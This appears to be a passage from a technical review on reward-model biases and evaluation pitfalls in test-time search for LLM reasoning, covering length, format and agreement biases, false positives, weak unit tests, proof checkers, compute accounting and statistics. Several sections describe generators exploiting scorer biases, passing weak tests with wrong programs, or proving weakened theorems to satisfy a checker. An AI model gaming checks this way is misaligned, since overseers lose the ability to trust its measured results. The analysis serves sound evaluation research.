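**Length** used to be the standard example of reward model bias, with longer answers scoring higher. *One Bias After Another* found the opposite bias in newer models. It took correct and incorrect GSM8K solutions of similar length and padded the correct ones to nearly three times their original length. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, scored the correct solution higher than the incorrect one 49.5% of the time before padding and 83.7% after. Four newer models did worse after padding, with one falling from 81.2% to 56.2%.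 Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

**Format** can matter even more. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed in *reWordBench* that in the mathematics part of a popular test for reward models, every preferred answer put its result in a box and every rejected answer put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced ranking accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%. Guessing gives 50%, so up to about half of the accuracy above chance depended on the format. In best-of-N, all candidates come from one generator and often share a format, so this bias has less effect on which one is selected.

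**Confident wording** also raises scores. In *One Bias After Another*, adding an expression of doubt to correct answers reduced the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. A preference for confident wording could legitimately help selection if the generator hedges more when it is likely to be wrong, because confidence is then evidence of correctness. It doesn't help if the generator always sounds certain.

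Reward models score some answers higher because of where they appear among the options. When *One Bias After Another* moved the correct option between positions A and D, the standard deviation of accuracy ranged from about 1 to 28 points, depending on the reward model and benchmark. A search on multiple-choice questions could therefore favour one letter. As discussed earlier, Li and colleagues suspect that reward models overrate rare wrong answers, which would be a related problem.

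**Agreement with the user** can make a reward model score a wrong answer above the correct one. On questions that the models otherwise got right, this happened 24% to 63% of the time when the user had suggested the wrong answer. The bias toward the style of particular language models is weaker on average but harder to remove.

Newer tests try to set such preferences against quality. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects pairs of chatbot answers in which one is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted, but people preferred the shorter one. A reward model that relies on length or formatting will fail on these pairs.

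When a reward model writes out its judgments, the wording of its instruction can also affect its accuracy. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that changing a few words of the instruction can move the F1 score for finding errors by 3 to 4 points, which is larger than many of the gains in this literature.

### Correcting the scorer instead of removing it

If the gain comes from a bias, correcting the bias should remove the gain. *One Bias After Another* tests this most cleanly for length. It finds the average difference between the reward model's internal states for long and short answers, then subtracts the part of each candidate's internal state that lies along the direction of this difference. The reward model, the candidates and the search otherwise stay the same. The table shows best-of-64 accuracy on 807 GSM8K questions with a 1-billion-parameter Llama generator, and the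 correlation between length and score among candidates for the same question.

| Reward model | Correlation before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.297 | 32.8% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | +0.030 | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.022 | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | −0.005 | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −0.024 | 65.8% | 65.7% |

Correcting for length did not reduce the gain from selection for the four newer models, so a preference for length does not explain that gain. There was very little to correct, because these models' scores had almost no correlation with length among ordinary candidates, even though the models showed a clear length bias on artificially padded answers. A bias that appears under deliberate edits may therefore not affect an actual best-of-N selection.

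The DeBERTa model gained 3.6 points but still performed very poorly. Xu and colleagues measured 54.0% on GSM8K for a single answer from a Llama model of the same size and generation. The prompts and settings may differ, but selecting answers with DeBERTa probably did worse than picking one at random, and length explains only a small part of the loss in accuracy.

An older correction removes the link between length and score across all questions pooled. The newer models had almost no preference for length among answers to the same question, but the correction created one, which lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%. As with ROC curves, measurements pooled across questions can be misleading about best-of-N.

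Zheng and colleagues corrected process reward models with a length penalty and a small network trained to estimate the effect of length. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama generator and a Qwen process reward model, best-of-16 accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 45.0% to 49.0%, and the selected solutions became 44% shorter. Other combinations of generator and reward model gained 0.6 to 3.2 points on MATH-500 and 0.2 to 1.1 on GSM-Plus, as long as the reward model itself stayed fixed. The shorter solutions are weak evidence, because any length penalty would produce them. The consistent accuracy gains are better evidence, but they could come from removing a harmful bias or from adding a helpful one, if shorter solutions are more often correct. A simple length penalty also shortened the selected solutions, by 11% on MATH-500 with their own base reward model, but left accuracy at 44.8%, so the improvement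 didn't come just from preferring short answers.

Training can also make a reward model less sensitive to wording. Wu and colleagues trained one to give paraphrases similar scores. On reasoning questions, the edits in their benchmark then lowered its accuracy by 15.8 points instead of 20.7, so most of the sensitivity remained. Its accuracy on the unedited questions fell from 86.6% to 84.9%.

Correcting one reward model preference can also increase the influence of another. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that when a generator is trained to exploit a preference for length, its outputs also agree more with the user, and vice versa. Testing only for the corrected bias would miss an increase in the other.

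### A penalty on unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of unusual answers in general rather than targeting a named bias. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal states on ordinary answers to GSM8K training questions. The system treats the network's prediction error on a new candidate as a measure of unfamiliarity and subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward.

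The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator and an older DeBERTa reward model. Each cell gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of candidates up to 512, then the accuracy with all 512. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them outside mathematics.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
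| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty largely prevented the decline on GSM8K, but with 512 candidates the penalty alone (middle column) scored within a point of the combination. On the other two benchmarks, adding the reward model's score to the penalty made the results worse. The reward model therefore contributed almost nothing as a judge of answers. Its internal states were still useful, because a version of the penalty built on a randomly initialised network reached only 72.9% on GSM8K with 512 candidates, against 79.8% for the original in the same comparison.

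The penalty is a preference for familiar phrasing, which other studies count as a bias. It works when familiar answers are more often correct, and this may be partly because of their format. According to the paper's appendix, most responses to easier problems contain the right answer, but some don't present it as instructed, and the penalty filters these out. The very low scores on MATH-500 suggest that format matters there too, since Xu and colleagues got 31.4% with a single answer per problem from a Llama model a third of the size.

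Filtering out badly formatted answers can raise measured accuracy a lot without selecting better reasoning. To measure how much of the improvement comes from avoiding the reward model's errors about mathematics, one could discard those answers first, then compare best-of-N with and without the penalty.

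## Checks on whether the selected answers are really better

A search that avoids badly formatted answers can raise scores without any improvement in reasoning, because a grading program gives no credit for an answer it can't find. How to interpret a measured gain therefore depends on the grader as well as the reward model. A reward model's bias can look like better reasoning if the grader shares that bias, checks only the final answer, or misses the errors that the search selects.

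### What a bias can do to a grade

If the answer key is sound, a scorer's bias can raise accuracy only when the feature it favours is correlated with correctness, as in the earlier example of a scorer that ranks answers only by length. The system then returns more correct answers, even though the scorer hasn't judged any reasoning.

Graders who compare answers without a key don't provide this protection. Suppose the grader gives each answer the same score as the scorer that picked the best of eight. The selected answer then beats a ninth, sampled separately, unless the ninth has the highest score of all nine. That happens one time in nine, so the selected answer wins 89% of the comparisons. This calculation doesn't depend on quality, so the win rate would be the same if the scores measured only length.

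A grader that shares only part of the scorer's bias can still produce a misleading result. Suppose length and quality vary independently among a generator's answers, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer picks the longest of eight. The grader judges each answer by its quality plus half its length, so length accounts for only a fifth of the variation in its judgments. The longest answer still wins about 68% of comparisons with a single sample, although its average quality is no higher. It would win 50% if the grader ignored length.

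Using a judge from another developer removes only the errors that the two models don't share. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight judges, which suggests that models can share many errors.

### A tree search graded by GPT-4

In *TreeBoN* (2024), Qiu, Lu and colleagues tested tree search on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. Their search generated 128 openings, kept the best 32, and generated four continuations of each. It repeated this until the answers had four segments, and a reward model then picked the winner. The baseline was best-of-128 with the same reward model and the same maximum number of generated tokens. GPT-4 compared the two winning answers in random order through AlpacaEval, an automatic evaluation tool.

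A different scorer guided the search. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The trained model gives text that resembles the preferred answers a higher probability than the original model does, so the ratio of the two probabilities can serve as a score. Qiu and colleagues summed the logarithms of these ratios over the tokens written so far, giving earlier tokens more weight.

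They also ran the same tree guided by the ordinary reward model, and best-of-128 with the DPO score as the selector. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each version to standard best-of-128 on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, at four limits on answer length. The DPO scores come from the better of the two DPO models they tried.

| Version | 192 tokens | 384 tokens | 576 tokens | 768 tokens |
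|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree guided by the ordinary reward model | 50.5% | 51.7% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Best-of-128 selected by the DPO score | 60.1% | 56.9% | 58.3% | 54.9% |
| Tree guided by the DPO score | 63.7% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 58.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The tree gave only a slight advantage when the ordinary reward model guided it, and none of those four results is clearly different from 50%. When the DPO score guided the tree, more than half of its lead at every length also appears in the middle row, which used no tree. The bottom row is another 2 to 6 points higher, but that difference doesn't isolate the tree's effect, because the bottom row used the ordinary reward model for the final choice and the middle row used the DPO score.

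Qiu and colleagues attribute the weak result in the top row to a reward model trained only on complete answers. They found almost no correlation between its scores a third of the way through an answer and its final scores. That check used answers to a single prompt and an older reward model, so it is weaker evidence than the studies mentioned earlier that found a fairly strong correlation.

The grader and the selector were different models here, so the 89% calculation doesn't apply. But the DPO models were trained on preferences from a reward model similar to the one that made the final selection, or in one case the same one. Guidance and selection could therefore favour the same features, and GPT-4 may favour some of them too. The win rates are not adjusted for length, although that would have been a simple check for one of the most likely shared preferences.

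The same paper also includes results graded against an answer key. On 100 GSM8K questions, the tree's accuracy ranged from 11 points below best-of-128 to 9 points above it, depending on the DPO model and the length limit. In a separate test with a process reward model, one version of the tree gained 7 points when answers were limited to 192 tokens and lost about 2 when the limit was 384. Best-of-128 was already right 97% of the time at the longer limit, which Qiu and colleagues point out left little room for improvement. The gain at the shorter limit probably came largely from finding solutions short enough to fit. The tree's advantage was less consistent in these tests than in GPT-4's preferences on open-ended questions, but that doesn't show those preferences were wrong.

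### Right answers with faulty working

Using an answer key avoids relying on a grader's taste, but the key usually covers only the final answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check the working of selected solutions step by step. They compared best-of-N, the weighted vote, Monte Carlo tree search and a form of beam search that divides its beams into independent subtrees to keep them diverse. Because the weighted vote selects only an answer, the graders read the highest-scoring solution that reached it.

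The generators were general-purpose Llama models and Qwen mathematics models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For best-of-N and the weighted vote, a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model scored solutions to 90 AIME problems. For the two tree searches, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model guided smaller generators on 100 problems from MATH-500.

The graders counted a solution as a false positive if it had the right answer but skipped an essential step, contained a logical or calculation error, or showed a misunderstanding of a concept or the problem. They ignored minor errors that didn't affect the answer and mistakes that the generator corrected. Logical errors were the most common type.

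In one published example, a Llama-style response divides a 2022 AIME counting problem into seven steps with headings such as "Simplify the formula". It gives the correct answer, 245, without writing down a formula or doing any arithmetic. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess would rarely succeed, but the generator may have seen the answer in training. In another example, the solution calculates a sum as about 3.32 instead of about 3.85. Its final answer, 3, is still correct because the question asks only for the whole-number part.

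The paper gives exact false positive rates for two 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME, using best-of-256. One was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, and the other was the standard instruction-trained version. The table converts the percentages into numbers of problems.

| Generator | Right final answer | False positives | Right with sound working |
|---|---|---|---|
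| Trained on final answers | 27 of 90 (30.0%) | 7 (25.9%) | 20 |
| Standard version | 25 of 90 (27.8%) | 4 (16.0%) | 21 |

The first model leads by two problems when scored with the answer key, and the second leads by one when scored by the human graders. Neither lead means much with 90 problems. But the correction for faulty working is larger than the difference between the models, and many gains from search in this literature are no larger than that difference.

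#### What the persistent gap means

For all four search methods, accuracy generally rose with N, whether judged by the answer key or by human graders, but it was always lower when judged by the human graders. Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that search doesn't effectively reduce false positives and that accuracy curves based on answer keys are less reliable than they look.

However, the gap can persist even when the gain is large and real. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 60% by the answer key and from 30% to 50% by the human graders. The gap stays at 10 points, but the search has added 20 points of soundly reasoned answers, and the share of false positives among the right answers has fallen from 25% to 17%. The paper plots its accuracies for different values of N without listing them, which makes it hard to tell how this share changed. The rise in the human-graded curve matters more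 for the question of bias, because better-looking final answers with faulty working can't explain all of the gain.

The rise doesn't show that the reward models favoured sound working, either. A scorer that only separated right answers from wrong ones would also raise human-graded accuracy, because some of the right answers have sound working. A direct test, which the study doesn't run, would compare each selected solution with a random candidate that reached the same right answer. If the reward models favour sound working, the selected solutions should have faulty working less often than the random ones.

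A reward model that favours long solutions might pick more false positives. On the three benchmarks the paper examined, false positives were 20% to 63% longer on average than all the solutions with right final answers. This difference could come from hard problems, which tend to produce both longer solutions and more errors. The 63% figure may also rest on as few as four false positives.

#### Why coverage suffers most

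Coverage is especially vulnerable to false positives, because every extra candidate is another chance for faulty reasoning to reach the right answer. Suppose a generator can't solve a problem but reaches the right answer by mistake in 1% of its attempts. With 256 candidates, there is a 92% chance that at least one has the right answer, though a random pick would still return it only 1% of the time.

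Coverage for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen generator on AIME was far above best-of-N accuracy when the answer key was used for grading, but the two were much closer when humans graded the solutions. *Curing “Miracle Steps” in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) similarly reports that coverage was much lower, and seemed to level off as N approached 64, when only candidates with sound reasoning were counted. The gap to oracle selection, which earlier sections used to measure how much a reward model misses, therefore overstates what even a perfect judge of reasoning could gain.

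False positives were also more common on harder benchmarks, and on AIME they were more common for the general-purpose models than for the mathematics models. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Checking the working is therefore most important when search improves a general-purpose model's results on hard problems.

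Wang, Yang and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With a weighted vote over 64 samples, it got 69 final answers right, and the graders found errors in the working of two of them. That error rate is much lower than those in the table, but many of the final write-ups left out so much that the graders couldn't check them properly. In both faulty cases, the longer reasoning before the write-up was correct.

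#### Replacing the human graders

Step-by-step grading is slow, so researchers would like a language model to do it. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested several models on 453 solutions that people had already checked, and even GPT-4o, the strongest, was poor at finding the false positives. They also plotted the generators' internal states for correct, wrong and false positive solutions, and the false positives were scattered among the others. The plot is only weak evidence that a scorer can't detect false positives, because two dimensions can hide a difference that a trained classifier would find.

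Proofs are harder to grade, since there may be no final answer to check. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of automatic grading for university-level proofs, found that language-model judges were too lenient. They gave some credit to anything mathematically coherent, even if it was irrelevant to the problem, and they rewarded invented proofs of impossible theorems. Tiwari and colleagues suspected that reward models similarly favor fluent text. If a reward model picks the most fluent of many faulty proofs and a lenient judge then grades it, the two errors reinforce each other.

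Final answers still give some information about the quality of a proof. *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, has 45 questions with both a final-answer part and a human-graded proof, and the correlation between the two grades was 0.51. GPT-5.4 led on both measures, with 75% on the final-answer parts and complete solutions to 49% of the problems, although the second figure covers a different set of questions. An answer key can thus rank models reasonably well while missing much of the difference between two solutions.

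### Programs that pass weak tests

For code, the scorer is often a set of unit tests. These have no learned preference for length or style, but they check a program only on chosen inputs, so a wrong program can pass if none of those inputs triggers its error. In one case, a program that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

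*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how often programs that pass the selection tests are wrong, by grading them with different tests. A generator wrote programs until one passed the original tests of HumanEval or MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. The much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ then checked whether that program was really correct. Grading with the original tests would have counted every accepted program as correct.

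Sampling programs until one passes the tests has a maximum accuracy that more attempts can't raise. Suppose 30% of a generator's programs for a task are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests. The first program to pass has a 30/35 (86%) chance of being correct, however many attempts it takes to find it. Weaker generators had a lower maximum accuracy, and many could never match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

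The share of wrong programs among those accepted also rises with the number of attempts. Although the attempts are independent, the mix of tasks with an accepted program shifts toward harder ones. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 80% of programs correct and 1% wrong but passing, and the rest are hard, with 1% correct and 2% wrong but passing. The last column of the table subtracts the wrong programs from the correct ones, which assumes that a hidden bug does as much harm as a correct program does good.

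| Attempts allowed | Passes the tests | Correct | Wrong but passes | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 41% | 2% | 39% |
| 10 | 63% | 54% | 9% | 44% |
| 100 | 98% | 65% | 32% | 33% |

The true rise is from 41% to 65%, but an experiment that graded the programs with the tests used for selection would show a rise from 42% to 98%. After the first few attempts, nearly all the newly accepted programs are for hard tasks, where most of the passing programs are wrong.

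Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern with real generators. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. That number depends on the chosen penalty. If wrong programs carry no penalty, as in an ordinary accuracy figure, more attempts never hurt, because the system stops at the first program that passes. This differs from best-of-N with a reward model, where a later and worse candidate can replace a correct one.

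The ceiling applies to a system that returns the first passing program, not to search in general. A system could instead collect several passing programs, run them on new inputs and vote on the results. That should help on tasks where most passing programs are correct, but it would fail on the hard tasks in the example if the wrong programs shared the same bug. The study also used tests written by people. Tests written by a language model could reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

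Style could help to choose among programs that pass the basic tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that the incorrect ones tended to follow naming, commenting and layout guidelines less well than the correct ones. A reward model that simply gave tidier code higher scores might therefore select more correct programs. The accuracy gain on the larger tests would be real, but it wouldn't show that the reward model had assessed the code's logic.

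### Proof checkers as scorers

A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of its language. If the checker is sound, no wrong proof passes, and learned bias does not affect the final selection. Accuracy then equals coverage, since the system can keep sampling until it finds a proof that passes. The checker may reject or run out of time on some valid proofs, but Stroebl and colleagues note that this matters less because the generator can write another proof.

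*VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) also used a checker to guide individual steps. Its 34-billion-parameter generator wrote programs in Dafny and Coq, languages in which a programmer can state and prove properties of the code. The search extended a partial program until the checker could judge it, then scored it +1 if it was valid so far and −1 if it wasn't. It dropped invalid beginnings at once, because nothing written later could repair them.

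On 15 problems, with a budget of 5,000 tokens per attempt, the search solved about 30 percentage points more than a baseline that wrote whole programs and checked each one. The baseline solved none of the Coq problems within that budget. A Monte Carlo tree search that used the checker only on complete programs came second. Programs from all three methods had to pass the same final checks, so reward model bias toward certain kinds of answers can't explain the difference. The result is good evidence that guidance can help a great deal when its rejections are never wrong, although 15 problems is a small set.

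A score of +1 is less informative than a score of −1. It means only that the program contains no error so far, so a valid but useless definition gets the same score as a helpful one. Process reward models that score the correctness of steps have the same weakness, as the endless list of sequence terms showed. Here the search could return to earlier points and try something else, which limits the effect of this weakness.

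The checker also can't detect whether the generator has proved the right property. In one problem, the generator had to write a function that repeats a number x in a list n times, then prove that the list has length n and contains only x. A proof of the length alone would be valid but incomplete. Brandfonbrener and colleagues guarded against this by adding a hidden statement of the full property, which the checker had to derive from the generator's theorem. This step would fail if the generator had proved something weaker.

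The hidden statement works well for the list problem because it relies on the language's own definitions of length and membership. It offers less protection where the generator writes the definitions. Another problem requires a program that simplifies arithmetic expressions, a definition of "optimal", and a proof that the simplified expressions are optimal. The hidden statement uses the generator's definition of "optimal", so a generator that defined every expression as optimal could apparently pass this check with a trivial proof.

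Searching longer doesn't solve this problem, for the same reason that more attempts don't fix weak unit tests. If 2% of attempts prove a weakened statement and 0.5% prove the intended one, four out of five accepted proofs will be of the wrong statement, however many attempts are made. Locking the theorem and all its definitions before the search begins would prevent the generator from weakening them, but someone would still have to check that they match what was intended.

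## Compute, tuning and chance in the comparisons

Each design so far is meant to change one part of a system and keep the rest fixed. The versions an experiment compares are called its arms. A difference between two arms can also come from unequal compute, unequal tuning or chance.

### Counting the compute

Suppose a beam search keeps 8 partial answers and generates 8 continuations of each, giving 64 candidates at every step. Each answer takes ten steps of 50 tokens. The generator has 1.5 billion parameters and the reward model has 7 billion. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, which gives these operation counts per question.

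| Method | Answers kept | Tokens generated | Tokens the reward model reads | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 8 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 68 |
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 544 |
| Beam search, reward model reads only the new step | 8 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 544 |
| Beam search, reward model rereads the whole partial answer | 8 | 32,000 | 176,000 | 2,560 |

Suppose best-of-8 is right 60% of the time, beam search 63% and best-of-64 65%. Beam search beats best-of-8 if the experiment matches methods by answers kept, but loses to best-of-64 if it matches them by tokens generated. If rereading is included, the compute used by the beam search would be enough for best-of-301, or for a majority vote over about 1,700 answers.

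Snell and colleagues would count this beam search as 64 generations. That makes the comparison with best-of-64 fair in the amount of text generated, but it leaves out the reward model's compute. By this count, beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets and often fell below it at large ones, so a comparison at a single budget could have favored either method. Other papers describe a search by the number of paths it keeps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a beam width of 4 throughout, but its searches score 16, 32 or 48 candidates per step.

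In the 23-benchmark comparison by Cinquin and colleagues, beam search generated 2.6 times as many tokens as best-of-eight. If only the tokens in the returned answers count, the order reverses, with 9 million for beam search and 82 million for best-of-eight, because the paper counts all eight best-of-eight answers as output. The computation or money needed to generate a candidate also depends on the set-up. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model running locally can draw many next tokens from one pass over the text, while a commercial interface may charge for each draw as a separate call.

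### Charging for the scorer

The amount of compute a scorer adds depends mostly on whether it generates text. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested a generative verifier that writes out a check of each solution before judging it. With 32 checks per solution, it matched a majority vote over four times as many solutions. But each check was budgeted at twice the length of a solution, so one solution with its checks took as much compute as 65 unchecked solutions, and the verifier used about 16 times as much compute as the vote. Across all the numbers of checks tested, the verifier needed up to 8 times the vote's compute to match it, and 128 times to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. The verifier did better at large budgets because the vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions.

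A reward model that only outputs a number can use far less compute than a generative verifier. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model to score 32 answers from a 32-billion-parameter generator. This added 2% to the compute used to generate the answers, while a generative verifier added over 150%. On AIME 2025, a plain vote over the 32 answers scored 66.6%, best-of-32 scored 60.8% and a weighted vote scored 68.8%. Counting the reward model's compute hardly affects this comparison, and best-of-32 scores below the plain vote even without counting it.

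How compute is counted matters much more when the reward model is larger than the generator. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) paired a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a 72-billion-parameter reward model and found that best-of-N, step-by-step guidance and budget forcing (making a model reason for a set number of tokens) performed about equally well at equal compute. Its formula counts four operations per reward model parameter for each answer scored, which is enough to read about two tokens, but the answers averaged 921 tokens. If the reward model read all of them, best-of-N used about 44 times as much compute as the budget forcing it was matched with, and budget forcing was clearly better for the compute used.

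Methods given the same compute limit may still use different amounts. Liu, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Bag of Tricks for Inference-time Computation of LLM Reasoning*, compared six methods under a fixed token budget. With a Qwen generator on MATH, voting used 1,878 tokens per question and scored 70.2%, while beam search used 836 and scored 49.2%. The difference in tokens may explain some of that gap, although more tokens don't always help. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy levelled off or fell as beams got wider.

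Mirzaei (2026) has a better solution in *Sample More, Reflect Less*. He counted the tokens each method used and compared the method with a majority vote that used the same number. He generated 16 answers per question once, then repeatedly drew smaller sets from them to plot the vote's accuracy against the tokens it used. None of the seven methods he tested reliably beat the vote when both used the same number of tokens. The methods included planning, debate and self-criticism but no trained reward model, so the result is only weak evidence about reward models. The procedure would work just as well for reward models if the count included the tokens they read.

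### Tuning

The earlier methods that Liu and colleagues list used temperatures from 0.2 to 0.9. In their own tests, choosing the best temperature improved accuracy by 2.3% to 4.8%. Choosing the best top-p, a setting that restricts the generator to its most likely tokens, improved it by 2.3% to 5.9%. These effects are as large as many of the search gains in earlier sections. If researchers tune their own method and leave the baseline at its default settings, tuning alone could produce the reported gain.

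The prompt can matter even more. Liu and colleagues obtained these results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator on MATH, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9.

| Prompt | Selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Give the answer directly | Majority vote | 11.8% |
| Reason step by step | Random pick | 40.6% |
| Reason step by step | Generator rates its own steps | 40.6% |
| Reason step by step | Generator rates its own results | 39.2% |
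| Reason step by step | Majority vote | 58.4% |

A paper that compared only the third row with the first could report a 29-point gain from self-evaluation. The random pick shows that the ratings added nothing and the prompt accounts for the whole difference.

The best setting also varies between benchmarks. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 0.8 raised the vote's score on a set of general-knowledge questions by 2.4 points and lowered it on MATH by 1.4. Li and colleagues found that best-of-N gets worse as the temperature rises while a vote barely changes, so a high temperature favours the vote in a comparison of the two.

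Tree search has an additional setting, the length of each step. Son and colleagues used 128-token steps and limited the guided search to between three and five steps to match its cost to that of best-of-N. That allows at most 384 to 640 tokens, well short of the 921-token average they used to estimate costs. They concluded that best-of-N is more reliable, but the guided search may have run out of tokens on many questions.

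The rule for combining step scores needs tuning too. In the experiments by Cinquin and colleagues, taking the lowest step score gave the strongest correlation with correctness, but taking the last one gave the highest accuracy, so it would have been hard to pick the most accurate rule in advance. Picking it after seeing the results inflates its measured accuracy. If six rules are equally good and their measured accuracies have independent errors of 1 point, the best of the six will look about 1.3 points better than it is. Rules applied to the same candidates make similar errors, so the inflation is smaller but doesn't disappear.

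*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) recommends tuning each model separately and then keeping its settings fixed across tasks. The same rule suits search methods, provided every arm gets the same number of tuning attempts and is tuned on questions that are not in the test. The paper also reports that moving a model to different hardware changed its accuracy on AIME 2024 by up to 8 points, which is a good reason to run every arm on the same machines.

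### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose two methods disagree on 10% of questions, meaning that exactly one of them is right. The better method wins 6% and the other wins 4%, so the true difference in accuracy is 2 points. The number of questions needed to detect it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − δ²) / δ²

where d is the share of questions on which they disagree and δ is the difference in accuracy. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which is called 80% power. With d = 0.10 and δ = 0.02, n is about 1,950. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the general formula.

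MATH-500 has 500 questions, so a comparison on it would detect this true gain of 2 points only about 29% of the time. The measured gain would have to reach about 2.8 points to be significant, so every significant result in favour of the better method would overstate the true gain. A year of AIME has 30 questions. At the same rate of disagreement, the methods would differ on three of them. Even if all three favoured the same method, two equally good methods would produce a split that uneven one time in four.

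The calculation assumes a paired test, which compares the two methods question by question. McNemar's test, the usual choice for right-or-wrong answers, uses only the questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong, and checks whether these split evenly between the methods. Pairing helps because most of the variation in accuracy comes from differences in question difficulty, and both methods answer the same questions. If each method had its own random set of questions and was right about 70% of the time, each would need about 8,200 questions. For other kinds of scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and the ordinary paired t-test work well on small samples.

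Papers on search rarely report how often two methods disagree, which readers need to know to judge a small gain. For example, the maximin search of Joo and Klabjan solved 19 more MATH-500 problems than ordinary beam search. If the two searches disagreed on 50 problems, that lead is 2.7 standard errors and very unlikely to be luck. If they disagreed on 100, it is 1.9 standard errors, just below the usual threshold for significance.

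### Repeated runs and repeated tests

Running the same method with a new random seed gives different answers, and this variation accounts for some of the disagreement between two methods. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over more seeds reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

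Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on small benchmarks. One of their 1.5-billion-parameter models averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The difference between two such models would have a standard deviation of about 6.8 points with one run each and about 2.1 with ten. For a tree search, each seed requires a separate run of the whole search, because paths within one tree share the same early random choices.

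A narrow margin of error may cover only prediction noise. Montgomery and colleagues report ±0.5 points for both the plain and the weighted vote on AIME 2025. They calculated this by repeatedly drawing 32 answers from the 128 they had for each problem. The weighted vote's 2.2-point lead is reliable for those 30 problems, but it amounts to only two thirds of a problem, and a different set of 30 could easily reverse it. The lead is more believable because the weighted vote also scored higher on the other three benchmarks.

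Testing many methods also makes chance findings more likely. With 36 independent comparisons between equally good methods, there is an 84% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which leaves 0.14% for each. Holm's less strict version compares the smallest p-value with 5%/36, the next with 5%/35 and so on, stopping at the first failure. In Mirzaei's study, ten of 36 comparisons showed a method doing significantly worse than the vote, and two of the ten remained significant after a correction across all 36. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction.

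With 36 comparisons, the correction also raises the number of questions needed to detect the 2-point difference in the example from 1,950 to about 4,100.

### Overlap with the training data

A reward model trained on the test questions may pick the right answers from memory without checking them. The earlier generator is right 30% of the time and has 94% coverage with eight candidates. If the reward model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions and scores the rest at random, best-of-eight will be right on 94% of the memorised questions and 30% of the others, or 43% overall. This 13-point gain could be mistaken for the gain from a moderately good verifier, but it would disappear on new questions.

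Montgomery and colleagues guarded against this by removing any training problem whose wording closely matched a test problem. That catches copies but can miss translations and thorough rewrites, and it doesn't cover what the underlying language model was trained on before it became a reward model. Training on similar questions can also make a reward model look better than it is, even if no test question was copied. This may partly explain why the reward model that Cinquin and colleagues used judged answers better on MATH, where it had been trained, than on MMLU-STEM.

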